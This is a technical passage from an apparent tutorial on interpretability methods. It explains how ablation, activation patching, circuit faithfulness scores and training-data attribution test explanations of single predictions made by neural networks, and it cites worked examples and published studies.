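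If editing the named cause has no more effect than the control edits, the researcher should first check that the test could have detected an effect. One way is to make an edit that ought to matter, such as changing "3/10" to "9/10" in an otherwise neutral review. If that edit moves the margin strongly, the null result is evidence against the claim that this prediction depended on the rating. A second cause, such as a complaint with the same meaning as the rating, could still be masking the rating's influence.

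## Ablating the implicated components

An ablation changes the model's computation while keeping the training data and the input the same. The researcher runs the original model on the original text, overwrites one component's activity partway through, and lets the run continue. Like an input edit, each ablation takes only one run. But later layers still use a value from the ablated component, and the researcher's choice of that value can determine the result.

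### The procedure for one prediction

1. Choose the component and the token positions at which to replace its activity.
2. Choose the replacement value, $a$.
3. Run the model normally on the input $x$ and record the margin, $m(x)$.
4. Run it again. Earlier components compute as usual, the chosen component outputs $a$, and later components work from what they now receive. Record the new margin, $m(x,a)$.
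5. Compute the effect, $E=m(x,a)-m(x)$, and repeat the procedure on random components of the same kind.

For an attention head, $a$ is a list of numbers, and for a neuron it is a single number. To change a sparse-autoencoder feature from activation $s$ to $s'$, the researcher adds $(s'-s)d$ to the model's activity, where $d$ is the feature's direction. Similarly, for any direction $v$ of length one, replacing the activity $h$ with $h+(c-v\cdot h)v$ sets its value along $v$ to $c$ and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged.

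### How the replacement value can change the verdict

Suppose one head outputs a single number, $a$, and later layers turn it into a margin of $0.6a-0.6$ for "negative". The head outputs 5 when a review contains a low rating and 1 when it contains a high one. Our review contains "3/10", so the head outputs 5 and the margin is 2.4. The researcher has a reference set of reviews, 80% of which have low ratings, and has predicted that ablating the head will lower the margin by at least 0.6.

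| Replacement | What would the margin be if the head... | Head's output | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | added nothing? | 0 | −3.0 |
| Mean | gave its average output over the reference reviews? | 4.2 | −0.48 |
| Resampled | responded to a random reference review instead? | 5 or 1 | 0 or −2.4, averaging −0.48 |
| Optimal | gave the fixed output that best preserves the model's predictions on the reference reviews? | 3.68 | −0.79 |
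| Patch from a matched input | responded to this review with "8/10" in place of "3/10"? | 1 | −2.4 |

The model gives "negative" a probability of 0.917 for reviews with low ratings and 0.5 for the others. If we measure the loss by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, the optimal fixed output gives "negative" its average probability across all reviews, 0.833, which corresponds to a margin of 1.61.

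For the same head, the prediction passes with three of the replacements and fails with the other two. Mean ablation has a small effect because most of the reference reviews resemble the one being explained. If the reference reviews had equal numbers of low and high ratings, the mean would be 3 and the margin would fall by 1.2. If they all had low ratings, mean ablation would change nothing. Zero ablation has the largest effect because no review makes the head output zero, and later layers respond to zero as they would to a rating higher than any in the data.

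If the explanation is that the head carried the rating's effect, the matched patch is the most direct test, because it changes only the part of the head's output that depends on the rating. The two texts should have the same number of tokens so that their positions correspond. Such pairs are hard to construct for some tasks, but testing a single prediction requires only one. If the explanation is about everything the head contributed, mean or optimal ablation is more suitable, and the specification has to include the reference set.

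### Lost information and misleading information

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can damage a prediction. Deletion removes information about the input that later components depend on. Spoofing supplies false information, so the model treats the input as a different one or the model enters a state that no training input produced.

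They illustrate the difference with a model that has two possible inputs, each with its own label, and only one component that distinguishes them. If the component's information is removed and nothing false replaces it, the model should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Patching in the component's activity from the other input removes the same information but replaces it with false information, so the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite.

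Optimal ablation is meant to keep spoofing to a minimum. It uses the constant

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb E_{X}\,\mathcal L\big(M(X,a),\,M(X)\big),$$

where $M(X)$ is the model's normal output on a reference input $X$, $M(X,a)$ is its output with the component set to $a$, and $\mathcal L$ is the loss between them. No replacement chosen independently of the input can have a lower average loss. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, each of which does at least as much damage as $a^*$, so their average does too. Zero, mean and resampled ablation all choose the replacement independently of the input, so any extra damage they do can't come from deleting more information. Li and Janson attribute it to spoofing.

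They measured this extra damage in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resampling, and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation. So most of the apparent importance under those three methods came from the replacement values. Patching in values from matched sentences with different names came much closer to optimal ablation, which caused 88.9% as much loss.

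Optimal ablation has limits, some of which Li and Janson acknowledge. Sometimes every possible output of a component conveys something definite about the input, so no neutral value exists. The fitted constant may also activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson consider this unlikely because dormant mechanisms would waste capacity, but some components are known to take over when another fails.

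The constant is optimal only on average, which is a further problem when explaining one prediction. In the example above, it lowered the margin more than the mean did, although it does less damage across the reference set. Fitting the constant to the input being explained would not help, because the best constant would then be the component's own activity, and every component would appear to have no effect.

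The choice of replacement can also change which layers seem to contribute to a fact. Li and Janson repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, removing the subject of a factual sentence with either random noise or an optimal constant, then restoring groups of five attention layers at the last token. With noise, the most effective group recovered 20.2% of the lost probability, and groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 7.0%. With the optimal constant, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%, while the earlier groups averaged only 1.7%. A researcher using noise could more easily conclude that the earlier layers contributed.

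### Total and direct effects

The procedure above measures a component's total effect, because later components respond to the changed activity. To find the direct effect, the researcher holds every later component at its original value, so that the change reaches the output only through the residual stream. If replacing a head's activity lowers the margin by 0.9 in total but by only 0.3 with later components held fixed, the other 0.6 passed through later components. If a later component instead compensates for the loss, the total effect can be smaller than the direct effect.

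If the proposed explanation is that a head acted through one particular MLP, the researcher can use edge patching, which replaces the head's activity only in that MLP's input. Patching all of the head's outgoing edges with the same value is equivalent to patching the head itself. A researcher can also isolate a whole path from input to output, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

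"Total effect" has another meaning in causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a cause according to the routes it takes. There it means the effect of the input change itself, such as the 1.4 fall in the margin after deleting "3/10" in the earlier worked example. The part that passes through component $e$ is its natural indirect effect. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define it for an input $x$ and an altered input $x'$ as

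$$S(e,x,x')=Y\big(x,M_e(x')\big)-Y\big(x,M_e(x)\big),$$

where $Y$ is the output measure and $M_e(x')$ is the component's activity on the altered input. The worked example measured exactly this when it gave the head the activity it has without "3/10", and the margin fell by only 0.1.

Many experiments patch in the opposite direction, restoring the original activity in a run on $x'$. The two methods can give different results. If an output requires two heads together, replacing either one destroys the output, but restoring only one doesn't recover it.

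### Removing a circuit and keeping only the circuit

When an explanation names a whole circuit, the researcher can ablate either the circuit or everything else. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists four versions of the test.

| Starting run | Intervention | Expected result if the circuit produces the output |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | Ablate the circuit | The output disappears |
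| Original input | Ablate everything else | The output stays |
| Corrupted input | Restore the circuit's original activity | The output returns |
| Corrupted input | Restore everything else | The output stays absent |

Suppose a prediction needs heads A and B together, but the explanation names only A. Ablating A destroys the prediction, so the explanation passes the removal test. Keeping only A also destroys the prediction, which shows that the explanation is incomplete. Now suppose A and B can each produce the prediction alone. The prediction survives whether we keep only A or ablate A, so A is sufficient but not necessary.

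Keeping only the circuit is a very strict test for most combined explanations. A claim that one head carried a rating's effect doesn't imply that the head could classify the review without the rest of the network, so removing the head is a better test of that claim. Restoring a circuit in a corrupted run is more lenient than it looks, because components outside the circuit can receive the restored activity and pass it on. Ablating all the edges outside the circuit in a run on the original input prevents this.

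*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, shows that patching can miss large differences between circuits. Twelve circuits from several families of language models all scored at least 0.91 on patching recovery. When everything outside the circuit was set to zero, their scores ranged from 0.24, for a circuit in Gemma-2-2B, to 1.00, for one in Phi-2.

### Faithfulness scores

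A faithfulness score measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. Miller and colleagues examined a well-known circuit for the sentences about Mary and John. Its discoverers had replaced everything outside the circuit with mean activity and found that 87% of the model's margin for the right name remained.

Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes to the method. Replacing edges instead of whole components raised the score, and the median went well above 100% when they ablated at the token positions the circuit specified. Ablating at every position lowered the score. Using activity from one random sentence instead of the mean also lowered it, although that difference was statistically significant only for whole components. Computing the mean from more sentences raised the score. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit scored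 the wrong name above the right one.

A score above 100% is no better than one equally far below it. It means the circuit produces a larger margin for the right name than the full model does, so some component outside the circuit must normally reduce that margin. An accurate account of the prediction would include that component.

The choice of replacement can also determine which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues tested this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so they knew what each part did. One edge carried only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The edge therefore seems unnecessary under resampling, which replaces its activity with activity from another input, but replacing that activity with zeros removes the position information and breaks the program. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of the circuit,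 but they recovered it perfectly when judged against the circuit needed under resampling.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. In the Mary and John sentences, zero ablation also tests the components that make the model produce a name. Mean ablation over similar sentences leaves those components in place and tests how the model chooses between names, which is usually the relevant question when explaining a margin between two names.

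### How stable circuit findings are

Automatic methods usually score every edge on many prompts, average the scores and keep the highest-ranked edges. Méloux and colleagues looked for instability at each step. With exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect. With edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The gradient estimate therefore adds noise to effects that already vary between prompts.

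They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Across three language models and three tasks, circuits from random resamples of the same prompts had an average overlap of 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their edges. The average overlap was 0.790 with newly generated prompts and 0.799 with paraphrases.

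Surprisingly, reusing old prompts changed the circuits more than generating new ones. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the mechanism is fairly robust to changes in wording and that the edge scores are sensitive to sampling. Part of the difference may come from the resampling itself, because drawing prompts with replacement repeats some and typically leaves out more than a third. The figure for paraphrases also excludes one of the three tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable.

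Changing the search settings had a larger effect. On a task where the model completes a year range with a later year, two searches of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct found circuits of 28 and 10 edges with an overlap of 0.086, or three shared edges. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so the test gave no reason to prefer either one. On the Mary and John task, the lowest overlap was 0.071, or one shared edge. But every circuit in that comparison disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so the low overlap is better evidence of failed searches than of rival explanations.

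More recent studies find some stability despite these differences. *CircuitKIT* reports overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 across three random seeds, but for whole components, which are fewer and easier to match than edges. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports an instability of 0.27 for circuits found by a search, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), circuits from two data samples shared 58% to 77% of their combined edges. The steering directions computed from those circuits were much more stable, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. An explanation that names a direction may therefore be easier to reproduce than one that lists edges.

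Better methods can reduce the instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces CEAP, a scoring method that finds more consistent circuits than a standard gradient method without making them less faithful. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit stays the same when a limited number of examples change. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. A circuit that meets this standard could still be unfaithful, because a search can make the same mistake every time.

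### Forecasting ablations with COAR

Instead of finding one circuit for a task, a researcher can estimate how much every component contributed to a single prediction. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, do this with COAR, short for component attribution via regression. They ablate a random 5% or 10% of the components by setting their parameters to zero, record the margin, and repeat this thousands of times with different random sets. Then they fit

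$$\hat m(K)=b+\sum_{i\in K}w_i,$$

where $K$ is the set of components left intact and $w_i$ is component $i$'s score. To forecast the margin after a new ablation, they add up the scores of the components that remain.

They check the forecasts on random ablations not used in the fitting, by correlating the forecast margins with the measured ones for each image. For a ResNet-50 with 22,720 components, the fit used 100,000 ablations per image. When 5% of the components were ablated, the average correlation was 0.65. Adding up the effects of ablating each component separately gave only 0.34. In a smaller classifier, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when the ablated share rose from the 10% used for fitting to 15%.

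A correlation of 0.65 means that the forecasts account for about 42% of the variation in the margin. It does not show that the forecasts are the right size, since doubling them all would leave the correlation unchanged. COAR should predict large ablations better than separate ablations do, because it measures a component's average effect while many others are missing. But if the explanation names one head, ablating that head in an otherwise intact model gives the exact answer, and no forecast is needed.

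Shah and colleagues also used the scores to choose ablations that would change a prediction. The ResNet-50 had labelled a picture of a ballpoint pen as a keyboard. Ablating three components corrected the label and left the average margin on other images almost unchanged. This is a harder test than a random ablation, because they had to use the scores to find a few components that mattered for one image. But the same method could correct every mistake in the validation set, with a median accuracy loss of at most 0.2%. A flipped label is therefore weak evidence about what caused the original error, as it is with unrestricted searches for input edits.

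COAR's scores include any artifacts of the intervention, as do scores trained to predict the effects of deleting text. Shah and colleagues note that setting a component's parameters to zero systematically shifts the model's internal activity rather than removing the component, so even accurate forecasts may reflect a good deal of spoofing.

### From an average over prompts to one prediction

Suppose the full model has margins of 4.0 and 0.5 on two prompts, and a circuit alone has margins of 3.0 and 1.5. Both averages are 2.25, so the circuit appears to recover 100% of the margin, but it recovers 75% on the first prompt and 300% on the second. Averaging those percentages gives 187.5%. In the Mary and John circuit, Miller and colleagues also found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores than comparing the averages. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, with a few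 in the tens of thousands of percent. Percentages can become this large when the full model's margin is close to zero, so for a single prediction it is safer to report the change in margin.

An average effect can show that a component usually matters for a kind of task, which makes the component a good candidate for an explanation. It doesn't show that the component mattered in a particular case, or even that it pushed in the usual direction. Suppose ablating a head lowers the margin by 0.8 on average, with a standard deviation of half the mean, or 0.4, a ratio Méloux and colleagues often found for edges. If the effects are normally distributed, the margin falls by less than 0.6 on about 31% of prompts. An average near zero is equally inconclusive, because it may combine large effects in opposite directions.

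The average is more informative when it covers prompts of the same form. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* finds that different sentence templates for one task activate distinct circuits and recommends searching for each template's circuit separately. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) similarly describes circuits for the Mary and John task that fall into families by template. For the review with "3/10", an average over other long reviews that end in a low rating would be more informative than one over all negative reviews.

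The test still has to use the original review. If ablating the head lowers the model's margin on that review by much more than ablating the control heads does, the researcher can repeat the ablation on several rewordings that keep the rating. A similar fall each time would mean the result doesn't depend on one exact wording. If the effect appears only with the original words, the head may still have helped produce this prediction, but the explanation should not say that it generally carries ratings.

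## Internal states the model never reaches on its own

When a researcher patches one head, the head's new activity is added to a residual stream that otherwise comes from the original input. Each may be natural on its own, but no input would produce both together. The result is an off-distribution internal state, a set of activations unlike any the model reaches on real inputs. As with strange inputs, the margin may then change because the combination is unusual, regardless of what the head normally does.

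### How two natural states make an unnatural one

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that this can happen with only two activations. Suppose the natural states of one class fill a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$. The patch comes from a run at $c+(u_1,u_2)$ and goes into a run at $c+(v_1,v_2)$. Copying the first coordinate gives $c+(u_1,v_2)$, whose distance from the centre is

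$$\sqrt{u_1^2+v_2^2}.$$

If the source is the rightmost point of the disc, $u=(r,0)$, and the receiving state is the top point, $v=(0,r)$, the patched state is $c+(r,r)$. Its distance from $c$ is $r\sqrt2$, about 41% further than either original state.

The same problem arises with more activations and other shapes. The only convex region that such patches never leave is a box with sides parallel to the axes, because in a box any value of one activation can occur with any values of the others. The proof shows that some patches leave any other convex region, but the share that do depends on the data. If we draw both states uniformly from the disc, about 9% of patches land outside it.

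Grant and colleagues then measured three common methods on language models:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two groups' average activations to a state.
- For sparse autoencoders, they replaced each activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it.
- Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns a rotation of the activations so that patching a few rotated coordinates gives the output a proposed explanation predicts. They used the Boundless version from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which also learns how many coordinates to patch.

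They used the earth mover's distance, the average distance that the points of one set have to move to match another set. For all three methods, the patched states were further from the natural states than a second set of natural states was. But the autoencoder result measures reconstruction error before any feature is changed. Adding only the change in one feature to the original activity, as described in the previous section, avoids that error. The distance also counts movement in directions that later layers ignore, so it can't show whether a method's conclusions are wrong.

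### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless when it doesn't affect the later computation. If the next step multiplies the state $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the patch adds a vector $v$ with $Wv=0$, then $W(h+v)=Wh$ and nothing downstream changes. A divergence can also be harmless if later layers depend only on whether a certain number is positive. Suppose that number is usually larger in long reviews. Copying it from a short negative review into a long negative one may create a combination that no review produces, but the sign and the output stay the same.

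A pernicious divergence activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, or changes the model's behaviour only in untested contexts. One example is a small network that assigns a state to class A if its score is above zero. The score is the sum of three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. Of the two natural states in class A, one scores 0.25 through unit 1 and the other scores 0.5 through unit 2. Both natural states in class B score zero.

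Adding the mean difference between A and B to the first B state raises its score to 0.5. The whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive in all four natural states, so this result doesn't show what normally makes the network answer A. The same patch raises the second B state's score to 0.25 through unit 1, which is also active in one of the natural A states. The success rate over both inputs would be 100%, which wouldn't show that only one of them relied on a unit the natural states use.

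To confirm that the divergence caused the flip, Grant and colleagues move the patched state to the nearest point on the line between the two natural A states, and the score falls to zero. However, that point is the average of the two A states. No input in the example produces it, just as none produces the original patched state, and the network doesn't label it as A.

The next version of the example adds a third label, C, and a number that represents context. The first patched state gives A when this number is below 0.75 and C when it is higher, although no natural state gives C while the number is below 1. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would see the expected answer, A, every time.

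### A patch that confirms a false explanation

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe an even simpler network. It copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3=x.$$

Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero. Unit 3 does the copying.

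Suppose someone claims that the network carries $x$ in the sum of units 1 and 2, and tests this by patching along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The hidden state is $(1,0,1)$ for $x=1$ and $(5,0,5)$ for $x=5$. The sum of the first two units is 4 higher for $x=5$, and the patch splits that difference equally between them, giving $(3,2,1)$. The output is $2\cdot2+1=5$, as the false explanation predicts. The patch used the difference in unit 1 to switch on unit 2, while unit 3 still held the original input.

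The same thing can happen in a transformer's MLP. In GPT-2 small, an MLP computes 3,072 activations and then reduces them to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on anything later. Activity along some of these dimensions still varies with the input. A search that rewards changes in the output can combine one of them with a direction along which activity normally varies little but would affect the output if it changed.

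Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the direction GPT-2 small uses to represent which of two names comes first in the sentences about Mary and John. They searched one MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and the residual stream just after it. They patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders and measured how much of the right name's margin over the wrong one disappeared. At 100% the average margin is zero, and above 100% it favors the wrong name.

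| What they patched | Margin removed, MLP | Margin removed, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All the activity | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that later computation ignores | 0% | 13.9% |

The last two rows are approximate for the residual stream because "later computation" covers only the three attention heads that earlier work described as mainly responsible for choosing the name.

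Patching along the learned direction in the MLP removed nearly half the margin, but patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. Removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore also eliminated most of its effect. The residual-stream direction passed both tests. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction isn't evidence that the MLP had learned anything about names.

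They found the same pattern when changing facts in GPT-2 XL, such as making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They also showed that such a patch is nearly equivalent to a common way of editing a fact in a model's weights, so an edit can succeed in a layer that never stored the fact.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard these results as facts about the geometry of a model's activations, and see no reason to expect activations to avoid directions that later layers ignore. They mainly argue that the test can reject a true explanation. In the three-unit network, everyone accepts that unit 3 carries the input. The part of its direction that affects the output is $(0,0.4,0.2)$, and patching along that part alone changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth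 of the full effect.

That figure depends on scaling. The vector $(0,0.4,0.2)$ has a length of about 0.45, and rescaling it to length 1 gives the full output of 5. Wu and colleagues say that the original test does rescale, and they expect this to increase the loss, but in this example it removes the loss. Their broader point still partly holds, because the test can't separate the two explanations in this network with or without rescaling. After rescaling, the readable part of the false direction is the same vector, so the false direction passes too. Without rescaling, the false direction keeps 40% of its effect and looks better than the true direction.

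Replacing the named units in full does separate them. If we copy units 1 and 2 from the run on 5, the output stays at 1, while copying unit 3 changes it to 5. The corresponding test in GPT-2 small is to patch the whole MLP, which gave the −8%.

The reply also points out that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find anything. They note that a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half the margin without changing the answer. But the average margin here was about 3.5, which makes the right name 33 times as likely as the wrong one, so removing 46.7% of it is substantial. Several components usually contribute to the answer in such tasks, and an explanation may name one that couldn't change the answer alone.

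Their objection to the factual experiments is stronger, and it also applies to explanations of single predictions. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. If a direction was trained to produce "Rome", its success in doing so shows little about how the model stores locations. To name a direction behind one prediction, a researcher should learn the direction from other examples and use that prediction only to test it.

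Neither side can settle what counts as a real part of the model by patching alone. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer of the three-unit network gives the false direction the role of unit 3. They also accept that an MLP could contain two real signals that cancel. They think this is unlikely because similar directions should exist in nearly every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and they would be surprised if all those MLPs took part in the task.

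Much of this dispute doesn't matter for a combined explanation. The claim that an MLP raised the margin is about its net contribution, and signals that cancel add nothing to that. The two groups also agree about where the name information is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, their direction in the residual stream produced the intended answer 70% of the time, compared with 4% for the one in the MLP.

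### Is an unnatural state enough to reject a result?

Rejecting every result that comes from an off-distribution state would be too strict. It would exclude most patches, including the matched patch recommended in the previous section, which gives a head the activity it has for "8/10" while the text still contains "3/10". It would also exclude the correct test in the three-unit network, since copying unit 3 gives $(1,0,5)$, another state that no input produces.

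An unnatural state is a problem if its unnatural part could have produced the result, and that depends on the claim being tested. In the previous section's invented example, setting a head to zero lowered the margin by more than the matched patch did. This result is good evidence that later layers respond to the head, but poor evidence of how much a high rating would have lowered the margin.

Some claims can only be tested with unnatural states. To check that later layers ignore a direction, a researcher has to push the activity along it, possibly further than any input does. Someone who claims only that adding a direction makes the model answer "negative" doesn't need a natural state either. But a researcher who gives a combined explanation claims that a component carried a cause's effect in the original run, and a pathway that is active only under intervention isn't evidence for this claim.

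The harm also depends on how detailed the claim is. A change that cancels out when the next layer sums its inputs is harmless to a claim about the whole layer, but it can mislead someone studying that layer's individual weights.

### Checking a patched state

The most direct check is to measure how far the patched state is from natural ones and compare this with how far natural states are from one another. Grant and colleagues also propose a test of whether the difference matters. They fit a flat surface through the natural states of the intended class that are nearest to the patched state, and find the point on that surface closest to it. They then add the difference between the patched state and that point to other natural states. If the output never changes by more than a set tolerance, they classify the difference as harmless.

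This fails in the three-unit network. Natural states there lie on the line $(t,0,t)$. The correct patch, $(1,0,5)$, is 2.8 from that line, farther than the misleading one, $(3,2,1)$, at 2.4. If we treat all natural states as one class, the remaining difference changes the output in both cases, so both patches fail the test. A large distance is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which explanation is false. Grant and colleagues also warn that their test can miss changes that appear only in other contexts.

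Another check is to vary the replacement, either by patching from several sources or by applying only a fraction $\alpha$ of the patch and raising it gradually. The second method gives a dose-response curve. In the network with labels A and B, the patched score of the first B state stays at zero until $\alpha$ reaches two thirds, then rises to 0.5 at the full patch. The sudden start is a reason to check which units have switched on, and here it would reveal unit 3. But many networks have natural thresholds, and a smooth curve is no guarantee. In the three-unit network, the false direction gives

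$$y=x+\alpha(x'-x),$$

where $x'$ is the source input. This is a straight line for every source, and patching unit 3 gives the same line.

Matched-size controls move the activity by the same distance in random directions to test whether any disturbance of that size would lower the margin. They are too weak a test for a learned direction, because the search has already picked out a direction with a large effect. A fairer control runs the same search on a component that can't contain the learned mechanism, such as the MLP with random weights.

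Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use the effect of patching the whole state as the reference for any learned part of it. For small changes, the effects of parts at right angles to one another add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. Suppose the input changes a state by $\Delta=(1,0)$ and the output rises at a rate of $w=(1,1)$. The effect of patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 is

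$$e(d)=(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta).$$

Patching the whole state has an effect of 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$ has an effect of 1.207, and patching only along the direction at right angles to that one has an effect of −0.207. If $w=(0,1)$, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. This is the case Makelov and colleagues describe.

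In six small language models, changing the direction found by DAS had a significantly larger effect than changing the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 residual stream locations tested, each at one position and layer. Inflated effects can therefore occur even in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend searching because it contains everything passed forward at a position. Their own accepted direction removed 140.7% of the margin, compared with 123.6% for the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the whole state's effect instead of pushing the output as far as possible, most of the excess disappeared.

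The excess was usually modest. At 4,300 places, DAS had an effect but patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, even when it was patched together with another part of the sentence. The median DAS effect at these places was 4% of the effect of changing the entire input. Measuring the excess for a single prediction takes only one more patched run.

### Training patches to stay close to natural states

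The counterfactual latent loss tries to prevent the problem while DAS is learning its direction. For each patch, the researcher finds natural states in which every variable already has the value it should have after the patch, and averages them to get a target $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$. The loss penalises the patched state $\hat h$ for being far from this target or pointing in a different direction:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CL}}=\tfrac12\lVert\hat h-h_{\mathrm{CL}}\rVert^2-\tfrac12\cos(\hat h,h_{\mathrm{CL}}).$$

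Grant and colleagues added a new loss to the usual DAS loss in an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model. When they gave the new loss a small weight, the patched states moved closer to natural ones and the patches produced the predicted output as often as before.

On artificial data with ten classes and two meaningful dimensions, they used a version of the loss that applies only to the dimensions DAS had identified. Training on this loss alone reduced the earth mover's distance along those dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was 0.999, versus 0.997 with the usual loss. The learned directions also worked better on classes left out of training. Across 30 training runs, differences in distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. But the runs used three different losses, which could have affected accuracy in other ways, so this result is weaker support than it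 looks.

The method needs natural examples with the right combination of values. Few existed in the language-model data, so Grant and colleagues had to generate them. The target is an average, which may be unnatural, as the average of the two A states was. They also caution that smaller distances don't guarantee that unused pathways stay inactive, and that the loss reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence.

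Patching the whole component is a simpler way to explain one existing prediction. Suppose giving a head its activity from the "8/10" version of the review lowers the margin by 0.9, while patching only a learned direction inside that head lowers it by 1.6. The effect attributed to the head should be 0.9. The extra 0.7 appears only because the second patch leaves out the rest of the head's change, which would have raised the margin again.

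## Causes whose removal changes nothing

Suppose a review ends "A complete waste of an evening. 3/10", and the classifier calls a review "negative" if it contains either a harsh verdict or a low rating. Deleting either one leaves the margin at 2.0, while deleting both lowers it to zero. An explanation that names the rating would therefore fail the necessity test, even though the model read the rating and the rating was enough to produce the label. But deleting the rating would also leave the margin at 2.0 if the model ignored ratings. A removal that changes nothing is therefore ambiguous, and someone defending a false explanation can blame the result on redundancy.

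### What counts as a cause

The Halpern–Pearl account of actual causation is an attempt to define what caused one particular event. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses Halpern's modified version, in which a set of events caused an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The events and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing the events would have prevented the outcome, if necessary while we hold some other variables, the witnesses, at the values they actually had.
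3. No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

An ordinary removal test checks the second condition without any witnesses. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example from philosophy to show what such a test misses in neural networks. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock alone would break it.

If both rocks hit at once, the case is one of overdetermination. Without Suzy's throw the bottle still breaks, and holding Billy's rock at what it actually did doesn't help, because it actually hit. Only the two throws together meet the conditions, so each throw is part of a cause but not a cause by itself. (The original Halpern–Pearl definition lets witnesses take values they didn't have, and counts each throw as a cause.)

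If Suzy's rock arrives first, this is a case of pre-emption, and Billy's rock flies through the space where the bottle had been. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock hit nothing, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw. Her throw was therefore a cause and his was not, even though the bottle would still have broken if we had removed only hers.

These verdicts are open to dispute. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) argues that both main theories in this tradition violate a principle about how causes of the two kinds should be treated. In a neural network, it is easier to establish what each intervention does than to settle how to use the word "cause". A researcher can remove A, remove B, remove both, and remove A while freezing B at its original activity, then report all four results.

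### Repeated facts in training data

*Integrated Influence* (2025) points out that when one training example is left out, any information it shares with other examples stays in the training set. A fact stated in 50 documents can therefore survive the deletion of any one of them, and often of most of them.

Attribution methods also become worse at finding all the copies as the number of copies grows. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on 50 invented facts, each stated in 1 to 50 differently worded documents. Recall is the share of a fact's $N$ documents that a method places in its top $N$. As $N$ rose from 1 to 50, recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, a gradient-based method, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. The experiment did not retrain the model without the listed documents. But a list with a recall of 0.45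 misses more than half of a fact's documents, so deleting the listed ones may well change nothing.

Part of the problem lies in the usual loss. If the model gives a token probability $p$, then

$$\nabla\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}=(1-p)\,\nabla\mathcal L_{\mathrm{nlo}},$$

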